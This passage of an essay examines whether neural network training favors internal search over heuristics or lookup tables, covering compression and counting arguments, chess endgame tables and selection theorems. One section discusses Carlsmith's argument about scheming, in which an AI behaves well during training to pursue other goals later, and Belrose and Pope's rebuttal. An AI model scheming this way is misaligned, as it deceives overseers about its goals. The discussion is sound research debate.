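Wentworth calls the underlying trick *problem relaxation*: ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution to guide search on the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the target. The route-finding algorithm A* can use that distance to decide which cells to explore first, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm would spread out in every direction. The same method works for many targets in the same maze. Because a short general method can produce useful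 heuristics, a system doesn't have to store a separate set for every goal. This answers part of Vendrov's argument, since problem relaxation greatly reduces the computation that search needs without making its description much longer.

Vendrov accepted that A* is search, but not that most human planning is. He said people might directly evaluate a few dozen possibilities, which he would call "not very search-like". He also objected that Wentworth's definition includes Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly. A third participant thought the definition would also include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

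The two definitions sort familiar methods quite differently:

| Method | Candidates it compares | Goals it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A* | many | any start and target on a map |
| Gradient descent | many | a very broad class of objectives |
| A person planning a shopping trip | a few dozen at most | almost anything |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination | none | linear equations |
| Thermostat | none | a temperature |
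| Full table for one maze | none | any target in that maze |

Vendrov's definition depends on the middle column and Wentworth's on the last. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut suggested a way to connect them. He would call a standard algebraic formula a heuristic, and reserve "search" for the thinking that proposes using the formula and checks whether it suits the problem. A practiced thinker may need only one proposal, but would have considered others if the first had failed the check. Researchers who look for search inside networks also have trouble defining it. *Searching for Search* (2022) notes that there are clear examples of search but no satisfactory account of the general class they belong to.

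### Combining heuristics with search

Much of this dispute disappears if a system can use both heuristics and search. One of the first comments on Vendrov's essay predicted that a network would learn a large number of heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that search comes in degrees, so what matters is how much of the narrowing of options is done by search. Suppose that heuristics reduce 32 legal chess moves to four, and a search then picks one of the four. Counting one bit each time the set is halved, the heuristics contribute three bits and the search contributes two.

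Vendrov applied similar reasoning to a network that internally runs five steps of gradient descent before acting. He would not call it very search-like, because the processes that chose the starting point and the error signal did nearly all the optimization. As heuristics improve, fewer candidates are left to compare, and a perfect heuristic would leave only one. Another view is that more capable models will have to rely more on search, because their heuristics fit less well as problems become more varied.

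Unfamiliar problems are the best reason to expect some search. Thane Ruthenis, also commenting under Wentworth's essay, argued that agents in the real world often face situations for which they could not have memorized even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, this selects directly for general problem solving, even without a preference for short descriptions. Training creates this pressure only if the training problems are unfamiliar in this strong sense. Even if no training example ever repeats, a good set of heuristics may cover them all.

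A participant in the discussion of Vendrov's essay made the stronger claim that a bundle of heuristics could not have invented the printing press or the steam engine unless a long process of trial and error had first supplied the right heuristics. People built both, the participant argued, without generations of breeding for better engineers. Vendrov attributed human success mainly to culture, since language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale even if individuals aren't especially good at searching. He also cited DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, as a capable system that very likely doesn't weigh many possibilities before it acts.

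These examples don't settle the question for either side. AlphaStar only had to play one game, StarCraft, and could learn heuristics for it over a long period of training. Inventions require someone to try alternatives, but much of that can happen in workshops and over many lifetimes, with each inventor changing a design that already works. The steam engine is therefore good evidence that search took place somewhere, but weaker evidence that it took place inside one person's head, and even weaker evidence that a network would search in a single pass.

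### The remaining disagreement

Wentworth's essay partly changed Vendrov's mind. He now expected training to produce something like A* inside networks, despite the computation it requires, because general methods for generating heuristics make such a search worthwhile. He still rejected the argument from compression. He thought that training with a penalty on large weights favors small weights rather than short programs, and he did not accept Wentworth's claim that compact solutions take up more of the parameter space. Wentworth also argued that search is useful for solving its own subproblems. Vendrov thought this would matter only in networks that can feed their results back into themselves, which a transformer can't do within a single pass.

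If "search" means generating candidates, scoring them and returning a good one, the two still disagree about whether a preference for short descriptions gives any reason to expect it. How many alternatives a trained network compares is a separate, factual question, as is whether it compares them within one pass or only across a chain of written reasoning. Evidence that a network accepts new goals would not answer these factual questions, because a system can accept any target without comparing anything, as the full maze table does. The 481-byte chess program compares a great many lines of play, though it can pursue only one goal.

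## The objection that the compression argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning also leads to conclusions known to be false. At least one of its premises must then be wrong, or hold only under conditions the argument leaves out. According to the compression argument, training favors short solutions and search is short, so training should produce search. This reasoning is so general that similar arguments seem to imply that networks sort lists by shuffling them at random, that bacteria plan, that language models store hardly any facts, and that neural networks learn nothing beyond their training examples. These conclusions are all false, but the arguments for them fail at different steps, and some of the failures do little to weaken the case for search.

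### Sorting by random shuffling

Vendrov comes closest to applying this objection to learned search. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* he suggests that the shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which shuffles a list repeatedly until it is in order. If training picked the shortest program that does the job, however long it ran, a network trained to sort should learn to shuffle. No usable network could work this way. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders, so a machine that made a billion shuffles per second would need about 77 years on average. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list and then merges them, needs at most 69 comparisons.

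The same thing happens with the 481-byte chess program, which searches only three plies ahead. A strict preference for short programs would favor removing this limit and the rule for scoring unfinished positions, because a search that reaches the end of every game needs only the results. The shorter program would play perfectly in principle, but it would take far too long to choose a move. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a game of 80 plies can go in roughly 10<sup>118</sup> ways.

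The compression argument doesn't need the faulty premise that running time doesn't matter. Hubinger and colleagues compare policies that perform equally well, and a program that runs out of time performs badly. A network with room for 50 shuffles, running bogosort, would sort a ten-item list about once in 73,000 attempts. Training would reject bogosort for its errors, however short the program was.

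Wentworth's example of problem relaxation shows that a more efficient search can still be short. A commenter on Vendrov's essay mentioned other general tricks, such as saving the results of smaller searches and reusing them. Each trick adds code once and then helps with many problems.

This answer may weaken the compression argument for search, though. Brute force is so short because it needs no stored knowledge of the task. A search that has to finish in time may need heuristics to guide it, and these make it longer. It then has to compete with heuristics that choose an action directly, and Vendrov's budget argument applies again. The general observation that search programs are short doesn't establish which of the two would win.

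### Spam filters and bacteria

Another form of the objection is that if a shortage of storage favors search, the systems with the least storage should search the most. Tiny spam filters would then be expected to plan, as would bacteria, whose genomes are far shorter than ours. But a simple spam filter adds up a weight for each suspicious word and compares the total with a threshold. A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* mostly keeps going while its surroundings get richer in food, and turns in a random direction more often when they don't.

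The objection depends on the mistaken assumption that search is the shortest policy for every task. Hubinger and colleagues apply their argument only to tasks that require a complex policy. This condition matters because even the simplest search needs code and an objective, which take up a fixed number of bits. If they take 4,000 bits, search can't shorten a filter that stores 300 weights of eight bits each, or 2,400 bits in all. Search wouldn't shorten a spam filter even if its code took no bits, because the program would have to score the labels "spam" and "not spam" and return the better one, and its scoring rule would already be the whole filter.

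Bacteria are a harder case, because they live in the same varied world as animals that plan. Hubinger and colleagues discuss plants, which raise the same problem. Their argument about variety implies that policies evolution tunes directly have to be very simple, whereas animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimization themselves. Yet plants and bacteria flourish, so a simple policy is evidently enough to leave descendants, and the condition isn't met for that task. The condition is probably met if the task is to do what people do.

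The condition that the task be complex answers the objection, but it is easy to abuse. Someone who calls a task complex whenever the successful system searches, and simple whenever it doesn't, can never be wrong. To make a prediction, one has to fix the required level of performance in advance and estimate the length of the shortest policy that reaches it without searching.

### Stored facts

The compression argument concludes that a system needs less built-in information if it can work out the important features of its environment at run time. If this held without limits, training would drop whatever a network could infer and leave it with few facts. But language models can recall a great many names, dates and places without looking them up.

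In a related exchange under Vendrov's essay, one participant argued that training tends to find models with short descriptions. Another replied that training had found GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and asked what its short description was. The first answered that the description only had to be *relatively* short and might run to 500 gigabytes, and admitted that this was a sloppy use of "short". The parameters themselves take up only 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a 500-gigabyte limit would not rule out any model of GPT-3's size. The first participant's more careful claim was that a model may memorize nearly all of its training data, but that training is less likely to find a model with any detail beyond that.

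The best reply to the objection is that arbitrary facts don't compress. A network can't infer a person's birth year from their name, so it must store the year if it has to give it. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) defines a measure of how many parameters this storage takes in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks that transformers contain as components. A fact pairs a key, such as a name, with a value, such as a year, each represented by a list of numbers. A network stores a set of facts if, for every key, its output matches the correct value better than any other value. The measure is the smallest number of parameters with which networks of a given kind can represent every possible assignment of values to keys.

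Simple counting gives a lower limit on this cost. With *N* keys and *M* possible values, there are *M<sup>N</sup>* possible assignments. A network with *W* parameters of *b* bits each has 2<sup>*bW*</sup> possible settings, and each setting represents at most one assignment. It follows that

$$W \ge \frac{N \log_2 M}{b}$$

Storing a million arbitrary facts, each with 65,536 possible values, requires at least two million eight-bit parameters. No method of inference can reduce this minimum. Real facts can take less storage because they often have some pattern. For example, a person's surname may help predict their country.

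Systems may also store things they could infer. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Real children instead have an evolved aversion to pain, which makes that reasoning unnecessary.

The last step of the argument should therefore be limited to the claim that training can drop information that the system can recover from its input with little computation. This claim still supports search in a maze-solver that receives the maze as input. But the limit weakens the case for search elsewhere, because a heuristic is often a stored answer that a search could have found with more computation.

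### The counting argument about goals

The most developed objection of this kind is aimed at *counting arguments* rather than the compression argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives their general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, made an argument of this form about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well for now, while a system that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are thus "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, which seems to be a reason to expect a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer only make the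 possibility worth taking seriously.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. In the parody, a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits matches its training examples but fails on new ones, and it can fail in almost any way. There are more ways to overfit than to generalize, so training should produce networks that overfit.

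Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The network trains on 992 of the problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Belrose and Pope could not compute the share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right, because it was too small for standard software. A rough estimate is one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>. If training picked one of these functions at random, a network would almost certainly not learn to add from 992 examples, but the network in this experiment did generalize. The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better.

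Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53 percent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent on new examples, even though many of the bad parameter settings lay close to the one it found.

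Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every outcome should get the same probability unless there is a reason to favor some of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, treating every resting orientation of a thrown die as equally likely implies that dice would often come to rest on a corner.

### Hubinger's reply and Belrose's answer

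Hubinger agreed that the parody fails, but for a different reason. In the comments on the essay, he argued that one has to count algorithms or parameter settings, because a count of functions ignores how many ways there are to produce each one. For example, if all the data points lie on a straight line, a great many programs compute that line, since one can add any amount of code that does nothing to the shortest one. A count of functions includes the line only once, alongside a vast number of functions that memorize the points and do something else in between.

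Another commenter illustrated this with numbers. Suppose a network is equivalent to a one-megabyte program, or 8 million bits. If a lookup table for the training data takes up half of the program, the other 4 million bits can take any values, which leaves 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> possible networks. A rule that fits into one kilobyte leaves 2<sup>7,992,000</sup>. Nearly all the networks that fit the data then contain the rule, so this count predicts generalization, which Hubinger regards as the most basic thing a theory of neural networks should get right.

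Belrose answered that the argument about scheming is most naturally read as counting functions, grouped by the goals they correspond to. Belrose also argued that Kolmogorov complexity is not the right framework for neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a circuit with fixed structure, size and running time rather than choosing among programs of different lengths. If the argument instead counts parameter settings, Belrose said, the claim that more of them lead to scheming is empirical and could easily be false.

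Hubinger accepted part of this. He said he would be happy to count settings of real networks, but didn't think anyone understood the space well enough to do so effectively. He called Kolmogorov complexity "clearly egregiously wrong" about some aspects of networks, though he thought it captured important facts about how they generalize. He also said one could easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size, but Belrose did not accept this. By the end, both rejected the count of functions, but they still disagreed about whether we can learn anything about networks by counting programs.

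### What carries over to search

This exchange is about scheming, and a system can search without scheming. The compression argument also assumes a preference for short descriptions, whereas the parody assumes that all functions are equally likely. Refuting the parody's premise therefore doesn't refute the compression argument.

Counting functions wouldn't help answer the question about search anyway, because a search and a set of heuristics that always give the same answers are the same function. Hubinger made a similar point on AXRP, where he said he defines optimizers by their internal workings because you can't tell from a purely behavioral definition how simple such a system would be inside.

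Counting parameter settings is relevant to search because Wentworth's claim that compact solutions take up more of the parameter space rests on it. Belrose's demand for evidence applies fully to this counting argument. The megabyte example compares a short rule with a table of training cases, but the rule could equally be a heuristic rather than a search. Favoring search would require showing that it leaves more parameters free than the best heuristics do.

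Functions with short descriptions also do not always take up more of the space of possible weights. A participant in the discussion of Vendrov's essay imagined a network that only multiplies its input by a square matrix of weights. Any change to those weights changes the function, so none of them can be idle, and simple functions have almost no advantage. This is an extreme case, because networks with several layers have many settings that compute the same function, but it shows that the advantage of short solutions depends on the architecture.

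Belrose and Pope also parody arguments from simplicity, which are closer to the compression argument. They write that an overfitted network could return the same number for every problem outside its training set, and that this is simpler than what a network that generalizes does, so training should lead to overfitting. The parody leaves out the bits needed to identify the training problems. A program that treats the 992 training problems differently from all others needs a list of them, and specifying 992 problems out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits. A program that adds every pair of numbers doesn't need the list. Description length therefore favors the network that generalizes, so the compression argument doesn't predict overfitting here.

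A further objection in the same essay concerns the meaning of "simple" and is harder to answer. The word could mean short in a code that gives short descriptions to the solutions training is likely to find. Simple solutions are then likely by definition, but nobody can know that search is simple without first knowing that training is likely to find it. Or it could mean short in an ordinary programming language. Search is then plausibly simple, but the claim that training prefers solutions that are simple in this sense needs evidence. Belrose expects no such evidence, and would be "shocked" if the simplicity that networks favor had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

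Finally, Belrose and Pope quote an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge against a planner that can take on any goal. Such a planner must keep information irrelevant to its current goal, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. On narrow tasks, the argument counts against search in Wentworth's broad sense, but much less against a search with one fixed objective, like the 481-byte chess program.

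### A narrower argument

Bogosort refutes the compression argument if the argument assumes that only description length matters. The addition example refutes any argument that assumes all functions fitting the training data are equally likely. The case for search depends on neither assumption. Spam filters, bacteria and stored facts only limit the tasks it applies to.

The remaining argument applies to tasks where any policy that doesn't search must be long, but the input, the system's stored knowledge and a short objective together determine which actions are good. A search must be able to find those actions within the network's limits on computation. For such tasks, training should favor search if the search and its heuristics constrain fewer parameters than the best policy without search, and if training favors solutions that constrain fewer parameters. Showing that a lookup table would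 be too large establishes neither of these two conditions.

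## How large lookup tables grow and what a length limit rules out

A limit on description length easily excludes full lookup tables, because their size can grow exponentially with the length of a task, while a program that computes the same answers can stay the same size. But short heuristics and direct calculations fit under the limit just as well as search does.

### A row for every history

When the right action depends on what happened earlier, a table needs a row for every history of observations, as Altair notes. If each observation takes one of *k* values, there are *k* possible histories after one step, *k*² after two, and so on. A table for a task of *T* steps needs

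$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} k^t = \frac{k^{T+1}-k}{k-1}$$

rows, and most of them belong to the last step, which alone has *k<sup>T</sup>*. Suppose a robot's only sensor gives one of ten readings. A task of six steps requires 1,111,110 rows. A task of twenty steps requires more than 10<sup>20</sup>, and every further step multiplies the number by ten.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* calls such a policy a table-driven agent, and uses an automated taxi to show that nobody could build one. A camera with 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits of color per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 800 billion bits in an hour, so the number of possible hours of video has about 240 billion digits. Most of these videos would look like static, but the number that compress to one megabit per second still has about a billion digits. Physicists usually put the number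 of atoms in the observable universe at about 10<sup>80</sup>, a number with 81 digits.

This growth comes from uncertainty about what the policy will observe. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the same actions always lead to the same observations, so a policy encounters only one history. It needs no sensor input, just a stored sequence of *T* actions. For example, a 1,000-step route through a single maze, with four possible moves at each step, takes 2,000 bits. If there are *M* deterministic environments, a policy encounters at most *M* histories and needs at most *M* × *T* rows. The number of rows grows exponentially with time only if unpredictable events keep happening, such as an opponent's replies or gusts of wind.

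A system can do well in training with far fewer rows than a table would need to cover everything that might happen, because it needs at most one row for each step that occurs in training. The astronomical row counts apply to the full table, so they don't show that a network lacks room to memorize its training examples.

Some tasks also don't require the history. In chess, the current position contains almost everything a player needs, so a table needs one row per position rather than one per game.

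### Chess endgame tables

Programmers have built complete tables, called endgame tablebases, for the last stage of a chess game. A tablebase records whether each position is a win, draw or loss with best play, and usually how many moves remain until a milestone such as checkmate or a winning capture. With seven pieces on the board, kings included, there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions. The complete tables take up 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

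Nobody has finished the tables for eight pieces. Lichess' *Op1* (2026) presents tables for positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. These make up 1.3 percent of the legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that occur in real games. Ronald de Man, who designed the format of the seven-piece tables, estimates the size of the full set in a forum post from May 2026 (syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). He had generated two of its 2,520 tables by then, and doubted that anyone would complete the set soon, if ever.

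| Tables | Legal positions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pieces, complete | 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 18.4 terabytes |
| Eight pieces, with opposing pawns | 5.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 69 terabytes |
| Eight pieces, complete | 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

Adding an eighth piece to chess endgame tables multiplies the number of positions by about 90. Compression is very effective but doesn't slow this growth, because the space per position stays about the same. The seven-piece tables take about 0.35 bits per position, and de Man's estimate for eight pieces works out to between 0.3 and 0.4. If a ninth and tenth piece each had the same effect, a set covering ten of the 32 pieces that start a game would take more than 10 million terabytes.

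A very short program can fill such a table. *A Simple EGTB Generator* (Muller, 2006) gives the code for one that handles any ending with three to five pieces and no pawns. The program works backward from positions in which White can capture the black king. It marks a position with Black to move as won for White if every Black move leads to a position that White wins. It then marks every position from which White can reach one of these, and repeats both steps until it finds no new positions. The web page containing the code and explanations has about 21,000 characters, or 168,000 bits. A single five-piece table, which the program produces in a few minutes, takes 2<sup>28</sup> bytes, or 2.1 billion bits, about 13,000 times as much as the page.

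These tables therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity despite their size, since a short program can print them. That program searches when it builds a table, comparing all of Black's replies in every position, so that a player can later look up the result without searching.

### From Block to Levesque

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a giant lookup table that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test has a fixed maximum length, the number of possible conversations is finite, so a large enough table could hold a sensible reply for every point in every conversation. The machine would seem intelligent while only looking up replies, so Block concluded that intelligent behavior isn't enough to establish intelligence.

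Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, objects that "large enough" may mean impossibly large. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he makes the point with a variant of John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions in a book. In Levesque's version, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sum.

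One possible book, Book A, lists the answer to every such problem, which takes 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Even if the universe had 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, Levesque's generous estimate, each atom would have to store 10<sup>100</sup> answers. A partial table would not help, because one with 10<sup>20</sup> answers would have only a 1 in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of containing a randomly chosen problem.

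Book B, which is closer to a pamphlet, has a ten-by-ten table for adding two digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that somebody who memorizes Book B has really learned to add, even without having heard of addition. He reasons that a small change would extend the method to lists of any length, whereas Book A must have a fixed number of pages.

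Book C lies between them. It stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10<sup>20</sup> entries. That was about the largest table anyone could build in 2009. To add a list of numbers, the reader looks up one sum at a time and keeps track of the carried digits. Levesque counts this as addition too, in a number system where each ten-digit number is a single digit. So a program can consist almost entirely of a table without being a lookup table for its task.

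Levesque concludes that no book can produce the right sums without adding. Once the table is too big, he writes, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and combine the pieces. His conclusion follows because he counts any such procedure as addition, however roundabout. He mentions that mathematicians in the 1960s found a much faster way to multiply long numbers than the one children learn, but that it is still multiplication.

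The same step doesn't lead to search. A table for this task is physically impossible, and Book B, which replaces it, fits in a pamphlet. Book B works out the answer directly, one column at a time, without proposing a sum and checking whether it is right.

### Harwood's bound

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood calculates how many correct answers it takes to show that a program of known length is not a lookup table. Suppose the program gives the right output for *N* different inputs. A table that did this would have to store something for each input and each output, so it would have 2*N* entries if all these strings were different.

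The entries can be codewords much shorter than the strings they stand for, but there is a limit to how short they can all be. If the table is to be readable without extra marks between entries, the lengths ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> of the codewords must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1$$

The inequality works like a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it and a two-bit codeword a quarter, so making one entry shorter leaves less for the others. When every entry appears once, the total is smallest if all the codewords have the same length ℓ. The budget then requires 2*N* × 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> ≤ 1, so ℓ is at least log₂(2*N*), and the whole table takes at least

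$$L_{\text{table}} \ge 2N \log_2(2N)$$

bits. The actual table program would be longer, because it also needs code to translate the entries and find the right one. If some entries repeat, the table can be shorter, since frequent entries can have short codewords. An entry that appears *n* times among the 2*N* takes log₂(2*N*/*n*) bits each time.

Suppose a program that follows Book B to solve Levesque's addition problem is 2,000 characters long, or 16,000 bits, and somebody tests it on 800 random lists. A table of these inputs and outputs would take at least 1,600 × log₂(1,600), or about 17,000 bits, so a program of this length that gets all 800 sums right can't be such a table. Harwood's own example is a program of a million bits, which would need about 31,500 correct answers to rule out a table in the same way.

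The bound assumes that the table stores its inputs, which is a serious weakness for policies because many tables don't need to. If the rows are in a fixed order, the program can calculate which row to read, and the table only needs to store the outputs. The maze table described at the start works this way. For its 159,600 pairs of cells and four moves, Harwood's method gives a minimum of about 3.4 million bits if the moves are equally common, but the uncompressed table takes 319,200 bits and the compressed one about 14,000. In the seven-piece chess tables, codewords for the positions alone would take about 50 bits each, while the real files use 0.35 bits per position in total.

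For scattered inputs, a *hash function* can do nearly the same job. It turns any input into a row number by a fixed calculation, and a suitable one takes only a few bits per entry. One of Harwood's commenters raised this possibility and suggested counting distinct outputs instead of tested inputs. In the addition example, this only requires more testing. With 1,600 different sums, the outputs alone need about 17,000 bits, so the conclusion still holds. But a policy that chooses among four moves has only four distinct outputs. A table with four entries takes eight bits, so counting outputs can never rule out that the program contains a table that small.

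Harwood replied that a program that calculates something about the input before consulting a table is no longer *just* a table, because the calculation captures something real about the function. That seems right, and it also applies to programs that mix search with stored answers. But it means the bound excludes only the extreme case of a pure lookup table.

A program may agree with the intended function on every test and differ from it on other inputs. Harwood accepted that a program short enough not to be a table could pass the tests and still be computing some other function. He also argued that in the interesting cases, such as people and language models, there are more possible inputs than the system could store, so a table must give wrong outputs for some of them. A commenter replied that the distinction would rarely matter in practice, because one can test a black box on a very broad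 range of inputs, and Harwood thought this was fair.

The size of language models supports Harwood's claim about storage. GPT-3's weights take up 2.8 trillion bits, and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. That vocabulary allows about 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> inputs of three tokens, or some 45 for every bit of the weights. The model therefore can't have a separate entry for each of them, let alone for each possible page of text. This count doesn't affect the proposal in *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, because the entries it describes are small pieces of computation that many inputs share.

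A commenter on Harwood's post argued that we nearly always learn more about a program's behavior from knowing which algorithm it uses than from knowing whether it is a table. Harwood did not disagree. This objection matters more than the others for the argument about search, because an adding procedure, a set of heuristics and a search may all pass the same length test and can still behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

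### The agent-structure problem

Harwood wrote his post as a small contribution to a larger question that Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019, whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index of posts on the subject, traces the question from Garrabrant through two essays by Wentworth. The first, from 2021, proposed looking for *selection theorems*, which would show what kind of internal structure a system must have if it has survived selection for certain behavior. The second, from 2022, applied this idea to Garrabrant's question.

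A large enough lookup table can behave like any agent, so tables are a counterexample to the claim that agent-like behavior requires agent-like structure. One way to answer this is to broaden the claim so that the structure can be either in the system or in whatever produced it. The chess tables would then fit the claim, because a program that compares moves had to generate them. But the broader claim is much weaker for trained systems, because gradient descent is itself an optimizer, and the claim could therefore be true of a network that contains no search.

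Altair keeps the question about the system itself and excludes tables by their length. His setting is a loop in which a policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the environment then changes and produces the next observation. Every policy runs in every environment of some class until time *T*. The procedure keeps only those that perform well and have short descriptions:

$$\{\pi : \text{performance}(\pi, T) \ge \alpha \ \text{ and } \ |\pi| \le L\}$$

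Here π is a policy, |π| its description length, α the required performance and *L* the length limit. Altair then asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. Suppose that a number *s*(π) measures this, with 1 for an ideal agent and 0 for a lookup table. The theorem he hopes for would provide a function *f* such that

$$s(\pi) \ge f(L, T, \varepsilon)$$

for every policy, where ε is how far its performance falls short of the ideal. Ideally, *f* would approach 1 as the runs get longer, the shortfall shrinks and the length limit tightens. Somebody who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it could have.

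Two choices keep the filter from removing every policy. First, *L* must be large enough to allow at least one real agent, because no policy performs well if the limit is too small. Second, Altair measures the shortfall from ideal performance instead of setting an absolute target, because a run of fixed length can go only finitely many ways, and a performance requirement that keeps rising will eventually exceed what any policy can reach.

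He is clear that this is not yet even a conjecture, because he has said what type of object each part is without defining most of them. A theorem would need at least the following:

- a class of environments, and some way of weighting them if there are infinitely many
- a measure of performance, for which Altair suggests expected utility, though he suspects that a ranking of outcomes might do
- a description length for policies that reflects how they work as well as what they do
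- a measure of agent structure

The last of these seems the hardest to supply, because the measure would have to give a high score to approximate planners that look nothing like the textbook version and a low score to heuristics that get the same results. Researchers can't agree on whether ordinary human planning counts as search, so they are still some way from such a measure.

The inequality also always holds when *f* = 0, so a useful theorem needs an *f* that rises above zero. This may be impossible for some classes of environments. If some short policies perform perfectly with no agent structure, *f* stays at zero however long the runs last. The wall-following rule is such a policy in mazes without loops. Altair allows for this outcome and says that proving it would be as exciting as proving the original idea.

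He also suggests some variations. One is to require policies to keep performing well as the class of environments grows, which would exclude any finite table without a length limit, because the table would run out of rows. Another, based on a condition of Wentworth's, is to require a policy to influence parts of the world that are increasingly far away. One could also try to prove a weaker theorem, for instance that policies with better than average performance have some agent structure, or that successful policies contain a model of their environment.

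Researchers have made the most progress on the last of these variations. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that policies competent at a wide enough range of goals encode a world model, and Cifuentes extended the result in 2026. LessWrong's index also lists a January 2025 post by Harwood that generalizes the good regulator theorem, an older result about whether a good controller has to model the thing it controls. These results concern the world model in Altair's picture of an agent, not the planning module.

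Harwood calls his bound a "very weak" selection theorem. It has the form of a selection theorem because it uses a limit on a program's length and facts about its behavior to draw a conclusion about its structure. But the conclusion rules out only one structure, the lookup table.

### What fits between a table and a search

Chess endings give a rough idea of how many other designs can meet a length limit. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* (2024), Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues stored the result of every position with three to five pieces in several ways, all of which give exact answers. Three of the methods use no knowledge of chess beyond its symmetries.

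| Method | Size on disk (MiB) |
|---|---|
| Flat table | 113,121 |
| Decision graph | 1,377 |
| Decision diagram | 786 |
| Minimized logical rules | 637 |
| Syzygy | 378 |

The decision graph tests one bit of the position at a time, such as part of a king's row number, and follows the branch for that bit's value. Branches that continue in the same way merge, which saves space. The decision diagram is similar but always tests the bits in the same order, so more branches can merge. Each logical rule fixes the values of some bits, leaves the others open and gives one result for all the positions that match. Syzygy, the format of the tablebases described above, is the smallest but the slowest, with an average query time about thirteen times the flat table's. It can omit some results because it works them out with a small search through captures.

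The logical rules are the most informative case. One rule covers many positions and, like a heuristic, gives its answer without comparing moves, but it is never wrong. The complete set is about 180 times shorter than the flat table. These files store results rather than moves, so a program that plays from them would still have to compare the positions its moves lead to. But it would not have to look many moves ahead, because it could find the result of each position without search.

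A limit of 1,000 MiB would therefore exclude the flat table, which is more than a hundred times larger, while leaving room for both the rules and the search program that generates the data. To show that the limit forces search, one would also have to prove that every policy without search is too long, or performs too badly, to pass. Harwood's bound can't prove this, because it counts stored pairs of inputs and outputs, and a rule can cover a million positions without storing a million pairs. Altair's theorem would prove it, but no such theorem exists.

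The chess figures provide some support for search. Muller's page is about 30,000 times shorter than the logical rules. His program doesn't handle pawns, but he remarks that one for endings with pawns could be even simpler, since those endings have fewer symmetries to exploit. When every position must be right, working out the answers seems to need a far shorter description than any set of rules that Gomboc and colleagues found.

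This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. The rules in that experiment could refer only to single bits of the position, so they had no short way to express an idea such as "the king is closer to the corner than its opponent", which a neural network might represent easily. Much of the length of an exact set of rules may also go to rare exceptions, which a policy can ignore and still win most of its games. And Muller's program is so short partly because it is allowed to run for minutes and fill the computer's memory with the same table that its short description seems to avoid.

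## What neural networks treat as simple

The search program for the chess endings was so short partly because Muller wrote it in a language with loops. A neural network has to express everything in weights, so the compression argument depends on which programs are short when written as weights, and on whether training prefers short programs at all. Researchers use "simple" for several properties, and search clearly has only one of them.

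### Four meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of simplicity that discussions of learned algorithms often conflate. *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a programming language such as Python. Hubinger usually means this, and search is clearly short in this sense. *Parameter simplicity* is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this meaning because it doesn't require choosing a programming language. It also suggests why training might favor simple solutions, since parameters that one algorithm doesn't need can improve performance elsewhere.

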